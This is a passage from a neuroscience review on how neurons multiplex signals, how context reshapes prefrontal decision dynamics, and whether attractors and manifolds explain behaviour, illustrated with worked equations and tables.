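Most of the remaining V1 triplets for separate patterns were single responses, and all of the remaining MT triplets for separate patterns were intermediate. When the patterns fused, about 78 per cent of the MT triplets were outside responses.

Jun's and Schmehl's teams suggest that switching helps the brain to treat two things as separate objects. Comparing fused with separate patterns doesn't establish this, because the patterns and tasks differed in other ways too. In MT, the fused patterns were 7 to 13 degrees wide and the separate striped patterns no more than 1 degree, and the monkeys had different tasks. Two large patterns in the same place may strengthen or suppress each other's effect on a cell, whether or not the monkey sees them as one object. Results from V4, a later visual area, don't fit the suggestion,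 since Jun and colleagues found mixtures there for both separate and fused patterns. A better test would use a moving plaid that can look like either one surface or two patterns sliding across each other, so that the number of objects the monkey sees could change while the stimulus stayed nearly the same.

The V1 result is also surprising because the cells had no obvious need to share their firing between the two separate patterns. Usually only one pattern lay within a cell's receptive field, the part of the scene to which it responds, so most V1 mixtures alternated between responding and not responding. Jun and colleagues suggest that this switching might help later areas, where receptive fields are larger.

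### Attention, normalisation and ordinary variability

Neurons' spike counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, for instance because the animal's alertness changes. This extra variance could make a cell's responses look like a mixture. Selecting cells with nearly Poisson responses to single stimuli reduces this risk, although Schmehl and colleagues accepted variances up to three times the mean. Their main results did not change when they lowered the limit to twice the mean.

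Recordings of several cells at once provide better evidence. Changes in alertness should raise or lower the activity of most cells together, so they can't easily explain negative correlations that depend on which pattern each cell prefers. Such correlations appeared in V1 when the patterns were side by side. Pairs of cells that preferred the same pattern had a median correlation of 0.25, while pairs with opposite preferences had a median of −0.05. Among mixtures, the figures were 0.49 and −0.14. When the patterns fused, the correlation was about 0.15 whatever the cells preferred.

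Normalisation is harder to exclude. In many brain areas, a cell responds less to a stimulus it prefers when other stimuli are present, so its response to two stimuli resembles an average. If the strength of this effect is fixed, the counts cluster around 20 and the test correctly rejects a mixture. But if the strength varies, so that the weight of A can take any value between 0 and 1 on each trial, the counts spread over the whole range from 10 to 30 without forming two clusters. Caruso's four possibilities did not include this case, and the monkeys averaged only about ten correct trials per condition, which is very few for distinguishing two clusters from a broad spread.

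The group's newer test, described in *Spike count analysis for multiplexing inference (SCAMPI)* (Chen, Groh and Tokdar, 2026), has a category for broad spreads of this kind. The group has counted this category as evidence of multiplexing, but variable normalisation could also produce such spreads. Liang (2026) used an extended version of the test in *Generalizing SCAMPI* and found that a substantial minority of neurons in the primary auditory cortex are consistent with multiplexing. Variable normalisation could also explain the results for any of these neurons that showed only a broad spread.

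Attention is the most plausible alternative. A monkey that has to look at two sounds may well attend to one and then the other, and Caruso and colleagues did not test for this. In one monkey, a cell's activity tended to match the sound the animal would look at first. Before the sounds began, the average voltage around the electrode also differed depending on whether cells went on to respond as if to A or as if to B. Both findings fit a bias towards one sound, possibly attention, that was already present when the trial started.

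In Jun's recordings from V1 with separate patterns, the monkeys were judging a third pattern on the other side of the screen. Jun and colleagues also argue that shifts of attention would make all the cells switch together, as happened in a simulation of attention. But when ten V1 cells were recorded at the same time over 18 trials, some responded as if to A and others as if to B on every trial. This rules out shifts of attention that switch every cell, but attention could have a weaker effect that biases most cells and leaves some unaffected. The cells did tend to favour the same pattern on the same trial, as a weak bias would predict.

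Fixed averaging and general alertness therefore do not explain the clearest cases, but variable normalisation and partial shifts of attention could still explain many of the others.

### Can other neurons separate the signals?

A cell that responds to A for a whole trial carries no information about B on that trial, so cells that switch between A and B only from one trial to the next do not carry two signals at once. The population can still carry both if different cells respond to different sounds, but a decoder must then distinguish the cells responding to A from those responding to B. Suppose 50 cells fire 10 spikes each and another 50 fire 30 each. A downstream neuron that adds up their spikes receives 2,000, the same total as if all 100 cells had fired 20 each.

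Caruso and colleagues describe two circuits that could separate alternating signals. In the first, each downstream cell responds only to a narrow range of input rates, because an inhibitory partner silences it when the input gets too strong. When the input alternates between 10 and 30 spikes per second, one cell responds to the low rate and another to the high rate. Each cell also excites itself, which keeps it active until its next turn. This circuit doesn't need a clock to track when the input switches. In the second circuit, a gate sends the input to one output cell and then to another, so the gate must switch in step with the input.

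Neither circuit has direct support from recordings. In a simulation in *Synaptic facilitation and learning of multiplexed neural signals*, synapses that strengthen with use learned to separate two merged patterns of spikes. The average error fell from 0.34 to 0.15 for the simplest patterns and from 0.68 to 0.42 for the most complex. This suggests that synapses could help separate the signals, although the simulation used patterns of intervals rather than alternating firing rates. The most important missing study is a recording of switching cells together with the cells that receive their output.

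### Several codes or several states

Switching suits the encoding view quite well. Each tuning curve remains valid because the cell responds at any moment as it would to one of the stimuli alone. The code only needs to add a schedule of which stimulus the cell responds to and when. On the mixed view, any one cell's schedule matters less, because both stimuli are represented somewhere in the population on each trial. But that view usually relies on a linear decoder with fixed weights, which would work poorly if the cells that carry a given stimulus changed from trial to trial.

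On the dynamical view, the responses to A and to B are two population states, perhaps attractors, and the population moves between them during a trial with both stimuli. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* proposes a similar explanation of multiplexing in the taste cortex of rodents, where neurons that respond to tastes also respond to cues and take part in decisions. If the whole population moved between two states, its cells should switch together. The V1 cells switched together only partly, which would fit better with smaller groups of cells switching separately. The voltage before the sounds fits both the dynamical view and the stored-structure view, because on both views the condition of the network when a stimulus arrives helps determine the response.

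### An experiment that would decide

To settle the question, experimenters would have to record many cells in the inferior colliculus, along with cells in an area that receives their output, while an animal reports two sounds, A and B. Trials with one sound would show how each cell responds to A and to B. On trials with both, a decoder could then estimate from moment to moment which sound each group was signalling.

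On some trials, a cue would direct the animal's attention to A. If attention causes the switching, periods of B-like activity should become rare. If the cells are multiplexing, these periods should continue, and the animal should still be able to locate B when the experimenters unexpectedly ask for it. The downstream cells should also separate the sounds, with one group following the A-like periods and another following the B-like periods.

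The last step would be to silence the switching cells for a few tens of milliseconds at a time, only while they are signalling A. If other neurons use the alternation between A and B, the animal should become worse at locating A but not B, and silencing the cells while they signal B should have the opposite effect. If the cells are averaging the two signals, silencing them at either time should make the animal equally bad at locating both.

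## How does context change the response to the same stimulus?

Attention may explain some of the switching between two sounds described in the previous section. Experimenters have more control if they keep the stimulus the same and change the rule that the animal follows. The rule might filter out irrelevant information before it reaches the cells that make the decision. It might instead change those cells' pattern of activity, or leave the pattern the same and change what the network does with it.

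Freeman's rabbits had learned something new between exposures to sawdust. But when an animal switches between two rules it already knows, lasting changes in the connections between its neurons are unlikely to explain why they respond differently to the same stimulus.

### Judging motion or colour

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to watch a patch of coloured, moving dots for three quarters of a second and then look at one of two targets. A mark at the centre of the screen indicated whether the correct target was the one that matched the direction in which most of the dots moved (the motion rule) or the colour of most of the dots (the colour rule). The strength of each kind of evidence varied from trial to trial, and the same dots could require opposite answers under the two rules. Over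 more than 280,000 trials, both monkeys relied mainly on the relevant evidence.

The researchers recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They obtained 388 single-cell recordings and 1,014 that each combined several cells. Most came from different sessions, so the researchers assembled the population afterwards from averaged responses. The cells had mixed selectivity, meaning that a typical cell responded to choice, rule, motion and colour at once. The researchers therefore kept the 12 directions in state space along which activity varied most, and used regression to find four perpendicular axes within them, one each for choice, motion, colour and rule.

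While a monkey watched the dots, the population's state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. It also moved out along the motion and colour axes, farther when the evidence was stronger, and returned by the time the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues interpreted these temporary movements as the momentary evidence and the position along the choice axis as the evidence accumulated so far. Changing the rule shifted the whole path along the rule axis but barely altered the directions of the other three axes.

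Irrelevant evidence still reached the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion under the colour rule pushed the state further along the motion axis than medium motion did under the motion rule, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, while medium motion had a large effect. In monkey A, the researchers also recorded from the middle temporal area, which supplies motion signals, and found no consistent change in firing with the rule. They concluded that the brain doesn't filter out irrelevant motion before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. They also rejected models in which the rule turns either the motion axis or the choice axis towards the other. The results for colour in monkey F were unclear because the activity patterns for colour and choice were very similar.

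### Selecting evidence after it arrives

Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a version of the task to find out how a network could ignore evidence it has received. They trained it to output +1 for one choice and −1 for the other, without specifying how it should reach the choice. The trained network's activity followed paths much like those of the monkeys' neural activity, but its motion and colour signals lasted until the end of the stimulus, while the monkeys' signals faded early.

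Under each rule, the network had a line attractor along the choice axis, with a stable state at each end, one for each choice. Evidence pushed the state off the line, and the network's dynamics brought it back, but not necessarily to the same point. The *selection vector*, s, determines where it returns. The dot product of s with a small push gives the distance the state has moved along the line once it settles.

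Suppose that choice lies along (1, 0, 0), motion enters along (0, 1, 0) and colour enters along (0, 0, 1). The selection vector is (1, 1, 0) under the motion rule and (1, 0, 1) under the colour rule. The dot products are:

- motion rule: (1, 1, 0)·(0, 1, 0) = 1 for motion, and (1, 1, 0)·(0, 0, 1) = 0 for colour
- colour rule: (1, 0, 1)·(0, 1, 0) = 0 for motion, and (1, 0, 1)·(0, 0, 1) = 1 for colour

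If x, y and z are the state's positions along the three axes, the following equations behave in this way under the motion rule:

τ dx/dt = y,  τ dy/dt = −y,  τ dz/dt = −z

The choice signal grows by the amount the motion signal loses, while the colour signal fades without adding to it. Under the colour rule, the first equation becomes τ dx/dt = z. Suppose a brief pulse contains 3 units of motion evidence for the right-hand target and 5 units of colour evidence for the left-hand target, with leftward evidence counted as negative.

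| Time since the pulse | State under the motion rule | State under the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3, −5) | (0, 3, −5) |
| τ | (1.9, 1.1, −1.8) | (−3.2, 1.1, −1.8) |
| 3τ | (2.9, 0.1, −0.2) | (−4.8, 0.1, −0.2) |
| After settling | (3, 0, 0) | (−5, 0, 0) |

The state ends up on the right under one rule and on the left under the other. But the second and third numbers are the same in both columns throughout, so a decoder would recover motion and colour equally well whichever was relevant.

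The rule can have this effect even though the connections, W, stay the same. In the network equation, the function f is flat below a cell's threshold. If the signal for the rule pushes a cell well below its threshold, small changes in the cell's input no longer affect its firing, so its connections temporarily have no effect. Each rule silences different cells and so leaves a different set of connections working.

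Unlike in the example, the trained network's inputs also directly pushed the state some way along the choice axis. If the input was irrelevant, the dynamics then undid the push. For instance, colour might enter along (1, 0, 2) while the selection vector under the motion rule is (1, 1, −0.5). Their dot product is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the state first moves one unit towards a choice and then moves back.

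### Is the irrelevant evidence suppressed after all?

The network showed that late selection would work and would produce activity like the monkeys', but not that monkeys select evidence this way. Langdon and Engel (2025) analyzed the same recordings in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. They argue instead that the rule suppresses irrelevant evidence and that earlier analyses measured activity along the wrong axes.

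Regression finds axes that correlate with motion or colour, but it doesn't ask whether activity along them affects anything. Langdon and Engel instead assumed that the population's activity comes from a small hidden circuit:

y = Qx

Here y lists the activity of all the neurons and x lists the activity of eight nodes, two each for the rule, the direction of motion, the colour and the choice. The matrix Q spreads each node's activity over many neurons. The nodes can excite or inhibit each other, and a computer searches for the Q and the connections between them that best allow the circuit to both make the correct choices and match the recordings.

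The researchers first tested the method on artificial networks with 50 units. In the small circuit they recovered, the nodes for each rule inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant evidence. When they weakened the corresponding pattern of connections in the full network, irrelevant colour began to influence the network's choices under the motion rule, as they had predicted from the small circuit. They trained 200 networks from different starting points and found some form of this suppression in all of them.

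When they fitted the circuit to the monkeys' recordings, irrelevant motion and colour were suppressed in both animals. The suppression was weaker on trials where motion and colour conflicted and the monkey chose wrongly, so it correlates with behaviour but hasn't been shown to cause it. When they removed the interactions between nodes, they found axes with much less suppression, as Mante and colleagues had. The full circuit accounted for only 11 per cent of the total variation in monkey A's recordings and 7 per cent in monkey F's, but the version without interactions accounted for about 1 per cent or less.

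The same activity can contain both kinds of axis. Suppose rightward motion adds 10 spikes to cell P under either rule, but adds 10 spikes to cell Q only under the motion rule, because the signal for the colour rule inhibits Q. If only Q affects the choice, motion won't affect the choice under the colour rule. A decoder that relies on P will still detect the full motion signal under both rules.

Langdon and Engel demonstrated this difference in an artificial network. Stimulating the network along the motion axis from the hidden circuit shifted its choices, while equally strong stimulation along a decoder's motion axis barely affected them. The irrelevant evidence that Mante and colleagues found could therefore be real without influencing choices. Whether that is true of the monkeys is unknown, since the researchers couldn't stimulate either axis in them.

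### Separate axes for separate tasks

Flesch and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the brain gives each task its own axis. *Context-dependent neural codes* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022) illustrates the idea with a shopper who judges fruit by size in one task and by colour in another. An orthogonal code represents a piece of fruit with size S and colour C as (S, 0) in the size task and (0, C) in the colour task. In the size task, a large green apple and a large red one produce the same point.

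A downstream neuron can then add the two numbers to get S in the size task and C in the colour task, without changing its weights. If the code were (S, C) in both tasks, the same neuron would get S + C, so its output in the size task would also depend on the irrelevant colour.

Artificial networks can learn such tasks in two ways. In the "lazy" regime, the network keeps a varied mixture of responses that would suit almost any task, and learning changes only how they are read out. In the "rich" regime, learning reshapes the responses around the task. The randomly connected cells of the mixed view are close to the lazy regime, while orthogonal codes belong to the rich one. Flesch and colleagues compared the two regimes with brain scans of people doing a similar task and with Mante's monkey recordings, and concluded that people and monkeys use a rich code. In their simulations, the rich code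 also seemed to resist noise better.

Their evidence supports suppression, since an orthogonal code drops irrelevant information. But brain scans average over many neurons, and the monkey recordings are the same ones in which Mante and colleagues found irrelevant motion almost intact. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found both relevant and irrelevant evidence in prefrontal activity. A code that shrinks the irrelevant dimension without eliminating it could fit all these results. Cashin-Garbutt also points out that if separate axes require new neurons for every task, a brain would eventually run out.

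### Rats that solve the same task differently

Different animals might also use different mechanisms. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats to listen to a 1.3-second series of sound pulses, each played from the left or right and high or low in pitch. Under one rule, a rat had to turn towards the side with more pulses. Under the other, it had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low.

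For a pulse to count more when it is relevant, its dot product with the selection vector must be larger under the relevant rule. If i is the direction in which the pulse pushes the population, the difference between the rules is

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

A bar means the average over the two rules, and Δ means the difference between them. The first term comes from a change in the input, and the second from a change in the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues split the change in the input into a part along the choice axis (direct) and a part at right angles to it (indirect).

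The table below illustrates the difference by following one unit of motion evidence through the earlier example. It adds a fourth direction, which the experimenter hasn't plotted.

| What the rule changes | Selection vector: motion rule, colour rule | Motion input: motion rule, colour rule | Immediate movement along choice axis | Movement after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,0), (0,1,0,0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
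| Input, directly | (1,0,0,0), (1,0,0,0) | (1,1,0,0), (0,1,0,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Input, indirectly | (1,0,0,1), (1,0,0,1) | (0,1,0,1), (0,1,0,0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

All three mechanisms solve the task, and in all three the motion axis shows one unit of motion under both rules. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with every mixture of the three. All the networks produced averaged paths like those of the rats and monkeys, so we can't tell from these paths which mechanism an animal uses.

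Brief pulses help distinguish the three mechanisms. If the rule changes the input directly, relevant and irrelevant pulses immediately differ in their effect on the choice axis. In the other two cases, the difference grows as the network settles. In behaviour, a direct change should make a pulse just before the decision matter as much as an earlier one. With a gradual mechanism, a pulse has had 63 per cent of its eventual effect if it arrives one time constant before the decision, but only about 10 per cent if it arrives a tenth of a time constant before.

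Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats and found that the speed of the neural effect varied widely, even between location and pitch in the same rat. This speed also predicted how the rats weighted early and late pulses. The correlation was −0.73, negative because late pulses count for less when the neural difference grows faster. They measured the neural effect from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural effect from pulses in the second half, so chance fluctuations in the same pulses can't explain the match. The correlation is based on only 14 points, two from each rat, but the theory had predicted it. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that every animal that performs well must use the same mechanism.

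### One set of recordings, several mechanisms

In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) tested whether the monkeys' recordings could distinguish changed inputs from changed dynamics. They fitted one kind of linear model in which the rule could change how activity evolved but not how evidence entered, and another in which it could change only how evidence entered. The two fitted almost equally well, and both did much better than a model in which the rule changed only the starting state.

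In monkey A, the motion input was 38 per cent weaker when motion was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the colour input was 22 per cent weaker when colour was irrelevant. The directions of the two inputs also turned by about 33 and 25 degrees. Mante and colleagues had seen a modest weakening too but judged it too small to explain the behaviour. A modest change can be enough if the part of the input that changes lies along the selection vector. Their analysis may also have concealed a direct change, because it forced the axes to be at right angles, so any part of the motion input that lay along the choice axis would have counted as choice.

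Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the network's state. In the network equation, the outside input enters inside the function f. If a researcher describes the state by each cell's total input, the evidence adds to that total in the same way under both rules, so any difference must lie in the dynamics. If she describes it by firing rates, the effect of the evidence depends on how steep f is at that moment, which the rule can change, so the same network has a changed input under this description. Pagan and colleagues, who include Mante and Sussillo, explain that the 2013 analysis described the state by total input and so couldn't have detected changed inputs in its networks. When they repeated the analysis with firing rates, most trained networks still relied mainly on the selection vector.

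This also makes suppression and selection vectors less opposed than they seem. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their own networks and think they describe what the inhibition does when disturbances are small. Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of the same circuit as an indirect change of input.

### Representations that warp

The models so far mostly compare a fixed arrangement of states under one rule with a fixed arrangement under another. A network might instead warp its representation as the context changes, stretching some distances between states and shrinking others. If four stimuli form a square with sides of 2 for motion and colour, a motion rule might turn it into a rectangle with sides of 3 for motion and 0.5 for colour. Motion would become easier to distinguish and colour harder, but the network would still represent both. An orthogonal code is the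 limiting case, in which one side has zero length.

In Li and colleagues' memory network, the cue changes both the connections between cells and a constant input to each cell. As the cue changes smoothly, the stable states move, and the surface on which the activity lies changes shape with them. The researchers removed one kind of change at a time and found that changes to the connections mattered more for patterns with equal numbers of on and off cells, while changes to the constant inputs mattered more for unbalanced patterns. The simulations covered memory retrieval but not a change of rule.

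Prefrontal representations appear to change during a decision. Aoi and colleagues found that activity first moved in a straight line and then rotated. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues likewise found that relevant evidence first affected directions in which activity faded within about a fifth of a second, and only later the directions that held the decision. The artificial network they analysed for comparison had no such early phase, so training a network to make the right choices doesn't guarantee that it will make them the way a monkey does.

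A new rule may also change which cells are most active. Shi, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Joint sparse coding and temporal dynamics support context reconfiguration*, analysed recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex of mice that sorted striped patterns first by stripe width and later by tilt. They compared only trials that required the same response under both rules. The 100 most active cells under each rule had 32 in common, compared with about 61 in shuffled data. A decoder identified the rule on about 83 per cent of trials, and a related analysis worked better when the activity was kept in its original time order.

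But the mice needed several sessions to learn each new rule. Some cells' responses could have changed in that time for other reasons, including representational drift, the gradual change in what neurons respond to while behaviour stays the same. The result is better evidence about relearning than about the rapid switches that Mante's monkeys made.

Relations between cells may change even when an animal's estimate stays stable. In *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity*, Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2024) had macaques navigate a virtual environment either mainly by sight or more by what they had learned about it. The animals kept track of what they needed in both conditions, but the statistical links between the firing of prefrontal neurons changed. Such links can change because cells share a new input, so the change doesn't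 show that the connections between the neurons were different.

### Perturbations that separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would push the prefrontal population directly along the motion axis, in the same way under both rules, bypassing the pathways that bring in the evidence. If the rule changes the selection vector, the push should move the animal's choice under the motion rule but not under the colour rule. If the rule changes only the input, the push should have the same effect under both. Experimenters would have to match the number of extra spikes, not just the stimulation, because an inhibited cell responds less to the same stimulation.

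Pushing neural activity in a random direction would also help distinguish whether context changes the inputs or the dynamics. The disturbance faded steadily in Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' model with changing inputs, but grew briefly before fading in their model with changing dynamics. Tracking the disturbance on single trials would require recording from many cells at once.

Experimenters could test suppression by stimulating a monkey's neurons along both kinds of motion axis, as Langdon and Engel did in their network. If only stimulation along the hidden circuit's axis changed the animal's choices under the motion rule, the evidence that regression finds would probably be irrelevant to the decision. If stimulation along either axis changed those choices, that evidence would be harder to dismiss.

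All these tests require control over patterns of activity in many individual cells. Pagan and colleagues silenced the frontal orienting fields, the rat brain region they studied most closely, and the rats became less accurate. This shows that the task depends on the region, but it doesn't distinguish between the mechanisms, because the same result would be expected under all of them.

### Adding context to the code

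An encoding theorist can accept that context matters and treat the response as a function of two variables, the stimulus S and the context C. A cell then has one tuning curve for each rule. This fits Mante's results quite well, since the motion and colour axes hardly turned between rules and the rule had its own axis. It also fits the earlier reply to Rahnev that other neurons can carry the missing information.

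Context can also change how neurons encode a stimulus, rather than simply adding to the response. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, recorded from the frontal eye fields of two macaques during two attention tasks and one location-memory task. One component of the activity distinguished attention from memory, and another distinguished the two attention tasks. A further component depended on the combination of task and location, so part of the code for location changed with the task. Some of the difference between attention and memory could have arisen because the memory task always came last in a session, or because it required an eye movement instead of a hand movement.

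If responses depend on context, the tuning curve is no longer a compact description. Eight directions of motion under two rules require 16 average responses. Ten more contextual factors, each with two values, would raise the number to 16,384 unless the theorist can say which factors combine simply. Like a supporter of the stored-structure view, she must also name the contexts before the experiment, or her theory could fit any result.

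The size of the second problem for the encoding view depends on the mechanism. If the rule filters evidence before it reaches the network, the problem is small, because the response to a stimulus already indicates whether that stimulus will affect the choice. But in the selection vector example, the motion and colour signals are identical under both rules, and only what the network does with them differs. An encoding theorist can correctly say that activity along the choice axis encodes the relevant evidence accumulated so far, but this describes only the result of the selection. To explain how the network selects that evidence, the theorist also has to describe its connections and dynamics.

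## Do attractors and manifolds explain behaviour or only describe activity?

A description of a network's dynamics explains what the network does only if the network has those dynamics. Recordings alone rarely establish this, because a low-dimensional surface fits almost any smooth data. Suppose experimenters record 1,000 unconnected neurons and smooth the firing rates so heavily that each is a blend of the same five slow curves. The population's path then lies in at most five dimensions, although nothing in the brain keeps it there. The choice of task can have a similar effect, as *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out: most experiments are low-dimensional, which may bias the activity that researchers see. For example, a monkey that spends every session reaching for eight targets may never produce the activity it uses to climb.

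A better test is to perturb the activity and watch where it goes. If the population has an attractor, its activity should return to the attractor after perturbations in some directions, whereas activity that merely follows signals from elsewhere should resume following them as soon as the perturbation ends. Even a clear result would describe only activity, so to explain behaviour, experimenters also have to show that the animal acts differently when the activity moves.

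### Moving a fly's compass

The fruit fly's brain contains a ring-shaped structure in which cells called E-PG neurons track the direction the fly is facing. At any moment, neighbouring cells covering about a quarter of the ring are active, and this "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) held flies in place while the flies beat their wings in front of a display that rotated when they tried to turn. The flies carried genes that made the E-PG neurons glow when active and respond to laser light, so the researchers could watch the natural bump and create an artificial one elsewhere on the ring.

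As the artificial bump grew, the natural one faded away. When the researchers turned off the stimulation, the artificial bump settled at a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted. If the E-PG neurons had only been copying a heading computed by another circuit, the artificial bump should have vanished when the stimulation stopped, and the natural one should have returned.

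Other circuits could also allow only one bump. In a simple winner-take-all circuit, the most active group of cells silences the rest, but nothing links neighbouring positions, so in darkness the bump should sometimes disappear and reappear far away. The real bump moved gradually to nearby positions, as it would in a ring attractor. Anatomy also supports this interpretation. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, a 2024 paper on the same circuit, cites evidence that the circuit's connections, as well as its activity, have the form of a ring attractor.

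Moving the bump did not significantly change the flies' behaviour, so Kim's experiment explains the activity but not what the fly does. In 2019, Jonathan Green and colleagues showed that shifting the bump can change behaviour. They studied tethered flies that walked for long distances at a constant angle to a landmark. When the researchers used a chemical to shift the bump, the flies turned as if they had gone off course, in the direction that would bring the bump back to its original position.

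### Two end points in the premotor cortex

The anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) of the mouse helps plan tongue movements. In 2019, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues trained mice to lick left or right according to a cue, but only after a delay. While the mice waited, the activity of ALM neurons moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. The researchers used light to briefly disturb this activity during the delay.

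A simple rule with two end points is

τ dx/dt = x − x³/100

Here x is the population's position along the direction that separates the two choices. The right-hand side is zero at −10, 0 and 10, but only −10 and 10 are attractors. If a disturbance moves the activity from 10 to 4, the activity returns to 10. If the disturbance moves it to −2, the activity moves on to −10 and the plan has changed. On a line attractor, the activity would stay at 4 or −2.

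After the disturbance, the mice's neural activity behaved as it would with two end points. It usually recovered, but occasionally it switched to the other end point, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. If the end points only summarised the activity that usually accompanies each choice, there would be no reason for a disturbed population to finish at one of them, or for the mouse's mistakes to match the one it reached.

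The experiment doesn't show that ALM produces the end points by itself. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues silenced ALM on one side of the brain and found that its activity recovered afterwards, but the recovery depended on the other side. The attractor may therefore belong to a larger loop.

Nor do two end points explain how the activity reaches them. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* describes models fitted to ALM recordings, in which differences first grow along some directions and only later collapse onto two attractors. A small example shows how activity that nobody plots can drive the activity that they do:

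τ dx/dt = −x + 4y and τ dy/dt = −y

If the state starts at x = 0 and y = 1, after time τ x has risen to 1.5 and y has fallen to 0.4. An experimenter who plotted only x would see a decision grow from zero but would not see that y caused it.

Similar experiments have disturbed activity that seems to act as a timer. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice had to learn how long to wait before licking, and neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum gradually increased their firing until the lick. Briefly silencing the frontal cortex paused the timer, while silencing the striatum set it back, and in both cases the mice licked later. The activity did not jump back to its usual schedule once the silencing ended, as would be expected if it only reflected a clock elsewhere.

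### A line attractor for aggression

*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reports that activity in one part of the mouse hypothalamus moves along a line during aggressive encounters. The activity's position on the line differed between the milder and more intense phases of an encounter, even when the mice weren't interacting. The paper suggests that the line keeps a mouse in an aggressive state between attacks.

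To test this, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, stimulated individual cells, which required holding the mouse's head still. A mouse held this way can't fight, but it can watch other mice fight. The researchers found a similar line in mice that were watching, and about 70 per cent of the neurons that contributed to it were the same as in fighting. They identified the cells that contributed most to the line, and those that contributed most to a faster-changing direction at right angles to it. They then removed the other mice and stimulated five cells at a time for two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

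The prediction depends on how quickly activity fades in each direction. In the table below, each pulse adds 1 unit of activity, which then decays with a time constant of either 100 or 5 seconds. Vinograd and colleagues estimated time constants of about 50 to 200 seconds for the line.

| Time | Slow direction (100 s) | Fast direction (5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| After first pulse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 seconds later | 0.82 | 0.02 |
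| After second pulse | 1.82 | 1.02 |
| 20 seconds later | 1.49 | 0.02 |
| After third pulse | 2.49 | 1.02 |

In eight mice, stimulating the line's cells moved the activity further along the line with successive pulses, although the effect levelled off after the third. In seven mice, stimulating the other cells pushed the activity off the line, and it soon returned. In the most informative test, the researchers first moved the activity along the line, then pushed it off, and it returned to its new position instead of its original one. Stimulating randomly chosen cells from outside both groups had neither effect.

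Stimulating five of the line's cells moved activity in the rest along it, which would not be expected if the line were only a statistical summary of activity during the fight. Slow changes inside the stimulated cells can't fully explain the result, because the remaining cells on the line still accumulated activity when the researchers excluded those cells and any others within 50 micrometres. Across the eight mice, the strength of the links between the line's cells accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how slowly activity along it decayed.

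This is good evidence for an approximate line attractor, but much weaker evidence that the attractor controls aggression. Stimulation caused no obvious change in the restrained mice's behaviour. Vinograd and colleagues note that more aggressive mice had more stable lines in earlier work, and infer that stronger links between cells might make a mouse more aggressive. That inference combines two correlations from different experiments, which don't guarantee that the strength of the links correlates with aggression. They also cite more direct evidence that both the line and aggression depend on receptors for the hormones oxytocin or vasopressin, but losing those receptors could affect aggression in other ways. The missing experiment is to move the activity along the line in a mouse that is free to attack.

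### What monkeys can learn to do with their neurons

With a brain-computer interface, experimenters can change the effect of neural activity without manipulating the neurons. The advantage, *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, is that experimenters know exactly how neural activity moves the cursor, because the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input.

In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues recorded 85 to 91 units at a time in the motor cortex of monkeys that controlled a cursor in this way. They found that ten dimensions captured the population's characteristic patterns and called this flat subspace the intrinsic manifold. They then changed the decoder and gave the monkeys a few hundred trials to regain control.

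Suppose there are only three neurons, A, B and C, and C always fires at the average rate of A and B. The cursor's speed to the right is initially A − B. A *within-manifold* change might make it B − A. The monkey can then use its existing patterns for different movements. An *outside-manifold* change might make the speed C − (A + B)/2, which is zero for every pattern the monkey normally produces. The cursor won't move until C stops following the average. The real outside-manifold decoders were less extreme, so the cursor still moved, but badly.

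The monkeys readily learned the within-manifold decoders and made much less progress with the outside-manifold ones. NICHD, the US child health institute, compares the change to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand. The manifold predicted which new decoders the monkeys could learn, which it should not have done if it only described how the neurons fired during the first task.

The Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up by Matthew Golub and colleagues, who found that monkeys learned by reusing their old patterns for new movements. This fits a simple strategy. If the cursor goes left when the monkey intends to go right, the monkey can aim left instead. The limit may therefore come as much from the movements a monkey can intend, and hence the signals that reach its motor cortex, as from connections within the motor cortex.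 In 2019, Emily Oby and colleagues reported that monkeys could produce new patterns after several days of training, so the limit isn't permanent.

In 2025, Oby and colleagues tested the order of neural activity patterns rather than the patterns themselves. As monkeys moved a cursor back and forth between two targets, the population's activity took one path through a ten-dimensional space on the way out and a different path on the way back. The researchers then displayed the activity from an angle that made this difference visible as a curve in the cursor's path. The monkeys couldn't follow one of the paths backwards when challenged to do so.

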